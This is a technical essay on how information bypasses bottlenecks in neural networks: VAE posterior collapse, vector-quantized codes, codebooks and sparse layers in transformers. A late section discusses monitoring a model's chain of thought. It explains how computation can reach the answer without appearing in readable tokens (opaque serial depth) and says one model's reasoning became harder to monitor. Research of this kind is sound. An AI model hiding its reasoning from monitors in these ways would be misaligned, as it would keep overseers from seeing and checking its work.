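In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues built a VAE for sentences and ran into posterior collapse. They wanted the code to hold global properties such as topic and style. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time. In nearly every training run, the KL term fell to zero and the decoder behaved like an ordinary language model.

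They tried two remedies. KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from zero to one during training, which lets the encoder store information in the code before the full penalty applies. Word dropout replaces a random fraction of the earlier words with an "unknown" token during training. At the extreme, the decoder receives no earlier words. They compared both settings on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The values below are for test sentences, in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

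| Earlier words | Language model without a code | VAE reconstruction | VAE KL term | VAE total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available | 100 | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Removed | 135 | 110 | 15 | 125 |

When the decoder could see the earlier words, the code added 2 nats to the loss and removed 1 compared with the language model. Without those words, it added 15 and removed 25. The VAE's total is only an upper bound on its true negative log-likelihood, while the language model's figure is exact, so the first comparison could be a tie. Removing the earlier words made the decoder use the code, but it raised the VAE's total from 101 to 125, and the generated sentences were no longer plausible English.

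The code did help with a task that needs information from the whole sentence. After training on about 80 million sentences from books, the language model and the VAE had to fill in the last fifth of a sentence. A classifier could tell the language model's endings from real ones 89% of the time, and the VAE's 86% of the time.

### Choosing what the code keeps

Chen and colleagues chose which information to withhold from the auxiliary input and leave to the code, whereas word dropout hides words at random. Their decoder was a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, but they let each prediction depend only on a small patch of nearby pixels. The patch is enough to predict texture, but the decoder has to get an object's overall shape from the code because the shape extends beyond the patch.

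On images of handwritten digits, the code used 19.2 bits per image on average, compared with 37.3 bits in a VAE whose decoder received no pixels. The reconstructions kept the overall structure of each digit but changed details such as stroke thickness. On another version of the digits, adding the code reduced the total from 87.55 nats per image for the PixelCNN alone to 78.53 for the full model, even with the KL term included.

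On small colour photographs, the code stored fairly detailed shapes when the decoder's patch was small, but only rough shapes when the patch was larger. The code often omitted colour, probably because nearby pixels predict it well. When Chen and colleagues gave the decoder only a greyscale version of the patch, the code kept more of the colour and the reconstructed objects were easier to recognize.

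This works only if the information a designer wants is hard to predict locally. In Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, small patches contain more meaningful variation than in digits, and some reconstructions lost the original's meaning.

### When the encoder learns too slowly

Chen and colleagues' argument concerns the best possible solution, but training can also end in collapse when a better solution exists. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the early stages of training, when the code and the data are almost independent. The decoder begins to associate some codes with some data, but the encoder is slow to produce the matching codes. The objective penalizes this mismatch, and the decoder can reduce the penalty by dropping the association. Once both networks have stopped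 using the code, neither gets much gradient towards using it again.

Their remedy was to update the encoder until it had nearly converged before each update of the decoder, which usually took 30 to 100 steps. They went back to ordinary training when the code's information about the data stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. These are their results on text from Yahoo, in nats per example:

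| Training method | Estimated cost of the text | KL term | Information in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, no code | 328.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Extra encoder updates and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| KL term permanently multiplied by 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 |

Annealing alone still ended in collapse. Combined with the extra updates, it beat the language model, so a code that carried no information was not the best solution here, but the improvement was only 1.3 nats out of 328, or 0.4%. The LSTM already predicted text so well from earlier words that a code could improve its predictions only slightly, which is probably why the code so easily stopped carrying information during training. The extra updates made training 2.2 times as long on this dataset and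 3.7 times as long on a set of Yelp reviews.

The last row shows that the KL term can overstate how much information the code carries. Weakening the penalty raised the KL term to 19.1 nats, but the code carried only about 3.3 nats of information about the text. The rest came from codes that no longer followed the prior, which also made the model's predictions worse.

### Recent theory and remedies

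Collapse doesn't require an auxiliary input. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed decoders that predict every data value from the code alone and model the errors as normal noise with a fixed variance. They derived that the code collapses when this variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the variance along the direction in which the data varies most. Even along that direction, the data then varies less than the assumed noise, so encoding the variation would add more to the KL term than it would remove from the reconstruction loss. In a test on artificial data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term reached zero at a noise variance of 1, as predicted. An unused code therefore doesn't prove that information is bypassing it.

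Autoregressive decoders are still the worst affected, and *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. The KL term pushes each σ towards 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ, which is roughly 2(1 − σ) when σ is near 1. The reconstruction term pushes the other way, but its force also weakens as the code gets noisier. If it weakens as (1 − σ)², then at σ = 0.9 the KL force is about 0.2 and the reconstruction force is 0.01, a ratio of 20 to 1. At σ = 0.99, the ratio is 200 to 1. A code number this close to collapse will therefore collapse completely. Demisse argues that the reconstruction force falls especially steeply in autoregressive decoders.

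Demisse's remedy gives the decoder a less noisy code than the one used to compute the KL term. The noise has standard deviation σ^λ instead of σ, with λ above 1, so for λ = 2 a σ of 0.5 becomes 0.25. On black-and-white digits, this reduced how many of the code's numbers collapsed from 16 to 1. But the KL term then underestimates how much information the code carries, and setting λ too high makes the codes drift from the prior, which harms generation. Demisse also trained two models with PixelCNN decoders that predicted images almost equally well, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension. One used 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity for the code as the other, so a model's predictive score is very little guide to whether it uses its code.

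Other recent designs change the auxiliary input. *PairAlign* (2026), which turns audio into sequences of symbols, identifies its main failure as "decoder bypass", in which the decoder continues the sequence from the earlier symbols and largely ignores the encoder. To counter this, it hides some symbols from the decoder, much like word dropout, but hides those near the start of the sequence more often because they tend to determine the rest. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) removes earlier words from the decoder's input entirely. The decoder produces all the words in parallel, so a sequence of codes, each depending on the ones before, has to represent their order.

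Image models can collapse under a strong KL penalty even when the code is the decoder's only input. *MacTok* (2026) counters this by hiding parts of the image from the encoder while requiring the decoder to rebuild all of it. The aim is to make the code hold information about the whole image, which the decoder can use to fill in the hidden parts.

A common method called free bits forces information into a code by setting a minimum for the KL term of each code number. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) considers a network that predicts one part of the data from another part, the context, and a code. If the context already supplies most of the answer, a minimum would fill the code with noise. The paper instead makes the prior depend on the context, so the KL term mainly penalizes information that departs from what the context would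 predict. The code can then stay informative without a minimum.

*A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs* (2026) gives a way to rule out complete collapse, where the code is the same for every input. It adds a small network that receives only the code. If that network's output varies between inputs, the code must vary too, though the decoder may still ignore it.

### Skip connections that start at the code

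A skip connection from the code to later layers of the decoder can also strengthen a bottleneck. It carries only information that has already passed through the bottleneck, so it does not create a bypass. It shortens the path from the code to the output, which should help that path learn, as in the three-weight model.

Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, connected the code to every layer of the decoder. They tested the design on handwritten digits with a PixelCNN decoder and a code of 20 numbers. The KL term is in nats:

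| Decoder layers | KL term, ordinary VAE | KL term, with skips from the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.31 | 13.40 |
| 3 | 10.12 | 10.71 |
| 6 | 8.82 | 9.77 |
| 9 | 7.14 | 9.34 |

Deeper decoders relied less on the code, and the skips partly reversed this. In the nine-layer model, the skips increased the number of code values that varied noticeably with the input from 8 to 13 and slightly improved the training objective. In a similar model with 50 code values, a classifier given only the code identified digits with 98.1% accuracy, up from 97.2% without the skips.

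Dieng and colleagues also give a theorem that the skips cannot reduce the information shared by the code and the data. The theorem compares a model that has skips with the same model after removing them, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained with skips will learn a more informative code than one trained without them.

On text, the skips had little effect by themselves. With an LSTM decoder on the Yahoo data, they raised the KL term from 0.005 to 0.34 nats, and only one of the code's 32 numbers was active. The decoder still received every earlier word, so it had little need for the code. The skips worked better with a slower training method that refines the code separately for each example. That method alone gave a KL term of 5.47 nats and 14 active numbers, and adding the skips raised these to 15.05 nats and all 32 numbers. Predictions got slightly worse, with perplexity (a measure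 of uncertainty about each word) rising from 59.85 to 60.87.

Skips in the encoder can be equally harmless. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a connection that carries pixel information around the first downsampling stage of an image encoder and into the code. The decoder still receives only the code. Training converged faster because the connection helped fine detail reach the code.

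### Using a skip to clean the code

When a designer wants to keep certain information out of the code, a skip around it can help. *Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure* (Kabus, Hackenberg and colleagues, 2026) models videos of a mouse's brain in which active neurons briefly light up against a mostly static background. The encoder shrinks each frame to a 24-by-16 grid of numbers. A sparse linear model predicts the next grid from the previous five, and the decoder turns the prediction into an image. The researchers wanted to read the relations between groups of neurons from the linear model's few nonzero weights.

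They averaged all the frames in the dataset and subtracted this mean frame from each input before encoding it. A skip connection then supplied the mean frame at the output:

reconstructed frame = (decoder output + 1) × mean frame

Kabus and colleagues show that, for one recording, adding the skip removed the background from the code, which had contained both the background and the neural activity. Small flashes that had been hard to make out then stood out. The average reconstruction error also fell, from 9.20 to 8.08 (in units of 10⁻⁵), but this is weaker evidence because the standard deviations were about 2.5 and 2.8.

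The mean frame is the same for every input, so this skip works like a learned offset and is not a bypass by the cut criterion. The model does have a bypass elsewhere. Each time the encoder shrinks an image, it keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 block and passes the positions of those values, which depend on the input, to the decoder to help it restore detail. A position takes at most 2 bits, but with 32 channels and three shrinking steps, each frame has 258,048 of them, compared with 384 numbers in the code. The comparison with and without the mean frame does not show how much these positions contribute to the reconstruction.

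A designer who needs to send input-dependent detail around the code can instead filter what the skip connections carry. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (Botero, Olney and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on radio signals, with a U-Net as its decoder. The latent code controls an attention mechanism that filters the skip connections and is meant to remove noise and interfering signals.

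These skips still bypass the code, like those in Guo's U-Net, which could rebuild images with its middle set to zero. The filter targets unwanted signals, so useful detail can still reach the output without passing through the code. With the encoder frozen, simple classifiers trained on its output averaged 77.7% accuracy across 15 tasks, including speaker recognition and earthquake detection. The encoder therefore learned useful features, but several other training objectives also shaped it, so the score does not isolate the effect of filtering the skips.

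## What do discrete codes carry when activations can go around them?

A VAE's code is continuous, so only the KL penalty limits how much information it carries. A discrete code has a fixed limit, set by the size of its codebook. In some image, sound and language models, however, information bypasses the discrete code through continuous activations or other codes.

### How vector quantization works

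For each vector h from the encoder, the quantizer looks up the nearest codebook entry,

k = argmin_j ‖h − e_j‖²

and passes e_k to the decoder in place of h. An image usually gets a whole grid of codes. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, use a 64-by-64 grid for an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

An autoencoder with such a quantizer is called a VQ-VAE. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *Jukebox*, which describes a music generator from OpenAI, give its loss as the sum of three terms:

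‖x − D(e_k)‖² + ‖sg[h] − e_k‖² + β‖h − sg[e_k]‖²

Here D is the decoder, and sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the value in brackets as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the third, the commitment loss with weight β, moves the encoder's output towards the entry. Many implementations drop the codebook loss and instead set each entry to a running average of the vectors assigned to it.

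The lookup passes back no useful gradient, so the straight-through estimator computes the gradient at e_k and applies it to h, as if the quantizer had left h unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that the codebook has two fixed entries, (0, 0) and (2, 0), the decoder returns its input unchanged, and the target is (0.8, 0.6). If the loss is half the squared distance to the target, it is 0.5 for (0, 0) and 0.9 for (2, 0). The encoder outputs (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to (0, 0), so the quantizer already selects the better entry.

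The straight-through gradient is the selected entry minus the target, or (−0.8, −0.6). A step of size 0.5 moves the encoder's output to (1.2, 0.5). A first-order estimate using this gradient gives a loss decrease of 0.5, but the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because (2, 0) is now the nearest entry. The next step moves the output back across the boundary, to (0.6, 0.8).

Meanwhile the second number has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. It will keep rising by 0.3 per step, because both entries have a zero in that position and the error there never shrinks. The commitment loss stops this. With β = 0.5, the two gradients sum to h minus the target, so the output settles at (0.8, 0.6) and the quantizer keeps the better entry. With β = 0.25, the second number stops rising, but the first still moves back and forth across the boundary.

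A skip around the codebook would receive an exact gradient, which adds to its head start over the encoder.

Another common fault is codebook collapse, in which most entries go unused. An entry that is never the nearest to an encoder output gets no updates, so it tends to stay unused. Dhariwal and colleagues reset such entries to recent encoder outputs.

They also measured how much error the quantizer adds. They compared the spectrum of the rebuilt sound with the original and reported the error in decibels, where lower is better. For their least compressed codes, the error was −15.9 dB with 256 entries, −23.0 dB with 2,048, and −40.5 dB with no quantizer. A continuous path beside that codebook could therefore have carried a lot of information that the codes lost.

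### When one code goes around another

One discrete code can also bypass another. The image model *VQ-VAE-2* has a top grid of 32 by 32 codes for overall shape and a bottom grid of 64 by 64 for texture, and its decoder receives both. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) explains that each level depends on the pixels separately, to encourage the levels to hold complementary information. But this also means that anything the top level could carry can go through the bottom level instead, which has four times as many codes.

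Dhariwal and colleagues tried the same design on music, using three levels with one code for every 8 audio samples at the bottom, every 32 in the middle and every 128 at the top. With 2,048 entries per codebook and 44,100 samples per second, the bottom level could carry about 60,600 bits per second and the top level about 3,800. The network made very little use of the top level, which sometimes collapsed completely, much as a VAE's code does in posterior collapse.

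To remedy this, they trained a separate autoencoder for each level, so that each set of codes was the only path from its encoder to its decoder. The reconstruction error from the top-level codes was then −8.3 dB, compared with +2.9 dB (an error larger than the signal) in the joint model, even though the joint model had trained for twice as long. They also tried making the lower levels encode only what the upper levels had missed. This moved more information to the top, but separate training worked better. The drawback of separate training is that the bottom codes repeat whatever the top codes contain.

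In *HQ-VAE*, Takida, Ikemiya and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in images. They measured the perplexity of each 512-entry codebook, which is roughly the number of entries in effective use.

| Images | Level | Grid of codes | Perplexity, VQ-VAE-2 | Perplexity, new training method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | Top | 32 × 32 | 106.8 | 406.2 |
| | Bottom | 64 × 64 | 288.8 | 355.5 |
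| Faces | Top | 32 × 32 | 24.6 | 125.8 |
| | Middle | 64 × 64 | 41.3 | 398.7 |
| | Bottom | 128 × 128 | 310.1 | 441.3 |

A perplexity of 24.6 means that each top-level code for a face carried at most 4.6 bits instead of 9. The new method selects entries at random, favouring near ones, and learns how much randomness to use. It raised the use of every level while keeping the same paths, so the route through the bottom codes can leave the top level idle but doesn't have to. However, perplexity describes only what the encoder sends, and a decoder could still ignore codes that vary a lot.

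Reyhanian and Wiskott give a reason why the training loss does not fill the top level with information. Reconstruction depends on the total amount of information and hardly at all on which level carries it. They compared a two-level model with a single-level one, matching the sizes of the latent grids and codebooks and resetting unused codebook entries in both. The two reconstructed ImageNet photographs about equally well. Making the bottom level depend on the top one made no measurable difference to accuracy either, although earlier work had found that this shifts information to the top level.

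This becomes a practical problem when a designer gives one level a special role. The speech codec Mimi trains one code per frame to match the output of a separate speech-recognition-like encoder, so that the code represents the content of the speech. The other codes are meant to supply the sound of the voice. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) explains that these codes quantize the whole frame in parallel with the content code, so they aren't limited to what the content code misses. Replacing the content code leaves them unchanged, and they may still carry the original words. The codec in S2, another speech system, instead subtracts the content code's entry from the frame first and quantizes only the remainder.

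### Codebooks inside a transformer

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to trained language models and then fine-tuned the models. Each codebook replaces an activation with the sum of the k most similar entries, usually out of 10,000. The codebooks act on the outputs of attention heads, feed-forward blocks, or both, before those outputs join the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues left the stream itself intact because it helps deep networks train.

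| Where the codebooks are | What enters the stream uncoded |
| --- | --- |
| Attention heads | Word embedding, feed-forward outputs |
| Feed-forward blocks | Word embedding, attention outputs |
| Both | Word embedding |

The embedding of the current word therefore always has a path around the codebooks. Information about earlier words can reach the current position only through attention heads. If every head has a codebook, that information arrives as codes, so the heads' codebooks together form a cut for the earlier words. If only the feed-forward blocks have codebooks, attention brings in the earlier words as continuous activations, which can reach the output without passing through a codebook.

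A cut made of many codebooks can let a lot of information through even if each codebook carries little. Each codebook activates eight of its 10,000 entries, which carry at most 91 bits. The larger of the two language models has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so its 384 codebooks can carry up to 34,944 bits at each position. That is more than twice the 16,384 bits in one of its hidden states, which has 1,024 numbers of 16 bits. A reader would have to examine 3,072 active entries at each position.

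Tamkin and colleagues measured how often this model, which has 410 million parameters, predicted the next token correctly on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on feed-forward blocks, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| Feed-forward outputs split into 16 groups, k = 64 | 48.5% |
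| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

With k = 8, codebooks on the heads reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. On simple children's stories, a one-layer model lost only 1.4 percentage points with codebooks on the heads and nothing with codebooks on the feed-forward block. These losses do not measure how much information bypasses the codes, since accuracy can stay high either because the codes carry enough information or because the uncoded paths carry what the codes leave out.

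Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of two-digit numbers from a 100-state machine in which each state can lead to 10 others. Without codebooks, 96.8% of the transitions the model generated were valid. With codebooks on the attention heads alone, using one entry from each codebook, 96.4% were valid. Adding codebooks to the feed-forward blocks cut this to 63.7%, and it took 128 entries from each codebook to bring it back to 95.8%. The model with codebooks only on its attention heads probably did much of its computation in the feed-forward blocks, where it can't be seen in the codes.

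They then edited the model that had one entry per codebook on both kinds of block. Some feed-forward codes were active only for a particular state. Replacing these with another state's codes moved the predicted probabilities for the next digit almost all the way to those of the new state, averaged over 500 random transitions. Changing a single feed-forward layer, or all the attention codes, had a much smaller effect. The only uncoded path in this model carries the current digit, which doesn't identify the state, so the result is little evidence about a model where a whole class of blocks has no codebooks.

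In the large language model, the researchers edited codes on the attention heads while the feed-forward outputs remained continuous. They found codes that were active throughout texts on a topic and switched them on for every token. When they replaced one of the eight entries in each selected head, the share of generated texts that mentioned football, judged by keywords, rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all eight raised it to 95%. For video games, the share rose from 2.5% to 55% with one entry replaced and to 75% with all eight.

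These edits prove that the codes affect the output, but not how much an ordinary prediction depends on them, because a strong enough change on one path can override whatever the other paths carry. A direct test would hold the codes fixed while varying the input, which neither editing experiment did. Tamkin and colleagues argue that a codebook prevents hidden signals because its unselected entries are exactly zero, whereas small activations in an ordinary sparse layer can still carry information. That is true inside the codebook, but blocks without one can still carry hidden signals.

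### ConceptLM

ConceptLM has a wider bypass. Liu, Song and colleagues designed this language model to predict text better, not to make the model readable (*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, February 2026). Each "concept" is a learned summary of four tokens, with no human label.

An encoder produces a continuous state h for each token. The model averages these states in groups of four and predicts the summary ĉ of the next group. It then adds the two:

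decoder input = h + ĉ

So the decoder receives the token states directly, along with the predicted concept. The first three tokens of a text have no prediction yet, so the model adds a vector of zeros.

Even ĉ is continuous rather than discrete. The model splits each concept into segments, each with its own codebook of 64 entries. For each segment, it computes a weight for every entry and passes on the weighted sum, which can vary continuously, whereas selecting one entry would limit the segment to 6 bits. Training also compares the prediction with the continuous summary, not its quantized version. Liu and colleagues quantize the summaries only to train the codebooks, so no path to the output includes a discrete choice.

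The codebooks may still help as a training device. In the largest GPT-2 version, with 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM lowered average perplexity over four text collections from 29.7 to 26.4. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.) An ordinary model with two extra layers to match the parameter count scored 30.0. ContextLM, a related model that predicts continuous summaries without codebooks, scored 25.9 at this size and was slightly worse than ConceptLM at smaller sizes. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from predicting ahead rather than from the codebooks.

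### Codes without a consistent meaning

Closing every bypass does not guarantee that a code is meaningful. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studied IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change. IRIS turns each image into codes from a codebook of 512. The codes are a true bottleneck because both the image decoder and the prediction network receive them in place of the encoder's vectors.

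The researchers ran the agent in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and used gradients to find the image regions most relevant to each code. They cropped those regions and compared them using a standard image classifier. If a code stood for water, for example, its crops should have looked alike. For most codes, the crops were barely more alike than random ones. A few codes consistently corresponded to things such as stone, grass or water.

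Eaton and colleagues suggest that training put no pressure on the model to give each object its own code, because the decoder rebuilds the image from all the codes together and each code comes from a vector that depends on the entire image. Their measurements are indirect, since they had to drop the 90% of relevance maps that were blank, and their classifier was trained on photographs, not game graphics. But the fault they describe is independent of bypass, because removing a skip connection could not fix it, and activations could still go around a codebook with perfectly clear entries.

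### Sampled words as a discrete layer

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each word or word-piece it samples is a discrete code, chosen from a fixed vocabulary and fed back in as input. People can read these codes, which makes them useful for monitoring the model.

When a language model answers after writing a chain of thought, its attention heads read stored activations from earlier positions (the key-value cache), including those computed from the original question. Information can therefore reach the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

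The cache can't provide unlimited sequential computation. An attention head in layer 20 reads activations that earlier positions computed below layer 20, so information passing through the cache never moves to a lower layer. It can return from the top of the network to the bottom only through a sampled token. If a 60-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest path through those tokens crosses 60,000 layers, compared with at most 60 for a path that avoids them.

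*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can interpret, such as sampled words. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so that the measure doesn't depend on how someone wrote the program.

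Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, but any valid circuit gives an upper limit. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the limits ranged from 4,490 steps for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

Other designs remove the limit that sampled words impose:

| Design | Longest path without readable text |
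| --- | --- |
| Standard transformer with a written chain of thought | One pass through the network |
| Looped transformer, which reuses its layers | One loop × number of loops |
| Continuous vectors fed back in place of words | One pass × number of reasoning steps |
| Lasting memory made of activations | No limit set by the network's size |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

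depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

A network with 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If it fed back continuous vectors for 1,000 steps, its depth would be about 4.9 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that write out their chain of thought.

They also count a token as readable only if the model learned to produce it from human text or similar material, the set of outputs has not grown to include new symbols or vectors, and the network still processes the tokens as the same kind of data. Training must not send gradients through the tokens. A typical VQ code doesn't qualify, because its entries acquire their meanings during the network's own training and the straight-through estimator sends gradients through the lookup. A token made by adding several token embeddings together, much as ConceptLM mixes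 codebook entries, doesn't qualify either.

A network with low depth can still do a lot of hidden computation, because a single pass can run many operations in parallel. Low depth also doesn't guarantee that the text is informative. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, words count as readable even if later training garbles them, because the measure has to be computable before training begins.

These causes are hard to separate in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. They think greater depth plausibly contributed to the difficulty of monitoring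 Astra, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

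## What passes around or through the gaps of a sparse layer?

Unlike a codebook, a sparse layer passes on continuous values, though only a few of them are nonzero for any one input.

### Why make a layer sparse?

Many neurons in an ordinary language model are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons. This works if few features occur at once, because they then rarely interfere. Researchers use sparse layers to undo the mixing. A sparse layer often has far more units than the network has neurons, so each feature can have its own unit. Only a few units are active for any input, so a person can describe the input by naming just those.

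Sparsity reduces the number of units someone has to read much more than it reduces the information a layer can carry. If 32 of 32,768 units are active, the choice of units can carry about 362 bits. If each active unit also has a 16-bit value, those values can carry another 512 bits. A label such as "text about music" describes when a unit is active but not how strongly, so it leaves the values unexplained, and they account for more than half of the total capacity.

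Some researchers build sparsity into a network before training it. Training can then adapt the whole network to get information past the restriction. Others fit a sparse layer to a finished network to explain it. The finished network can't learn to avoid the layer, but the layer may miss part of the computation. Training the layer may also favour a solution that works differently from the original network.

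### Small activations that LayerNorm enlarges

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built approximate sparsity into the feed-forward blocks of Anthropic's language models. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Multiplying each number by its fraction leaves a single large value almost unchanged but shrinks a signal spread over several neurons. This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

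With this change alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation, removed the loss in performance. Models with both changes, from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

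However, LayerNorm also enlarges signals that SoLU has shrunk, as a layer with four neurons shows:

| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is ten times the largest in the second. After LayerNorm, it is only 1.7 times as large. The softmax divides the whole vector by one number, and LayerNorm gives the same result whatever that number is:

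LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division therefore changes the activations a researcher inspects but not the model's output. The factor exp(x) does affect the output, because it makes large values dominate small ones in the same vector. As a result, small values spread over several neurons can have a large effect mainly when no neuron is strongly active.

To check whether this happens, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The test was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

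Mixed features leak through the layer rather than bypass it, probably because of optimization pressure. The models lost performance when SoLU suppressed these features and regained it when LayerNorm let them use the features again. This evidence is circumstantial, since LayerNorm may also have made training easier, which was the original reason for adding it.

The researchers also rated 60 SoLU neurons and 60 ordinary ones at each of five model sizes, without knowing which were which. They spent one or two minutes looking at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, and counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of those activations. For models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the added LayerNorm but without SoLU scored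 about halfway between the two designs.

These ratings used only the strongest activations, taken before LayerNorm, so they could hardly detect the leakage. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. They still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that anyone who looked only at its activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

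### A dense matrix beside the sparse code

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to explain a trained network. The SAE turns an activation into a long code with few nonzero values, then rebuilds the activation from the code. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a linear path beside the sparse code:

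f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 32, the sparse part's output can vary in at most 32 directions while the same units stay active. In Pythia 160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 numbers, the skip matrix W_skip has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights and can pass on information in all 768 directions.

Paulo and colleagues put each trained replacement into the language model and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. They also had another language model write an explanation of each unit, then tested whether a judge model could use the explanation to tell which texts activate that unit. Random guessing would score 50% on this test.

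| Model and active units | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M, 32 | Loss increase | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| | Explanation score | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | Loss increase | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| | Explanation score | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | Loss increase | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| | Explanation score | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
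| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Loss increase | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |
| | Explanation score | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |

In Pythia 160M, most of the gain in explanation scores came from using a transcoder instead of an SAE, while the skip connection mainly reduced the loss. Replacing a block increased the loss only slightly in every case, but the block is only one part of the model and the residual stream still passes around it. Veit and colleagues deleted an entire block from a residual network, and it also lost little accuracy.

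The explanation scores cover only the sparse units, so they wouldn't fall if the skip did work that nobody could interpret. A single ReLU neuron shows how much work a linear path can take over. Its output can be split into a linear part and a symmetric part:

ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2

If u has a standard normal distribution, the output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, of which the linear part accounts for 0.25, or 73%. A skip could supply that part exactly, leaving the sparse units to account for the remaining 27%. Real feed-forward blocks receive inputs that are less regular, so 73% is not an estimate for them. Anyone who examined only the sparse units would still miss whatever the linear path contributes.

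The skip connection has an early advantage during transcoder training. W₂ and W_skip both start at zero, but W_skip can immediately begin fitting the part of the block that is linear in x, while the encoder weights W₁ receive no gradient until W₂ has moved away from zero. The optimization pressure acts on the transcoder and cannot change how the original language model works.

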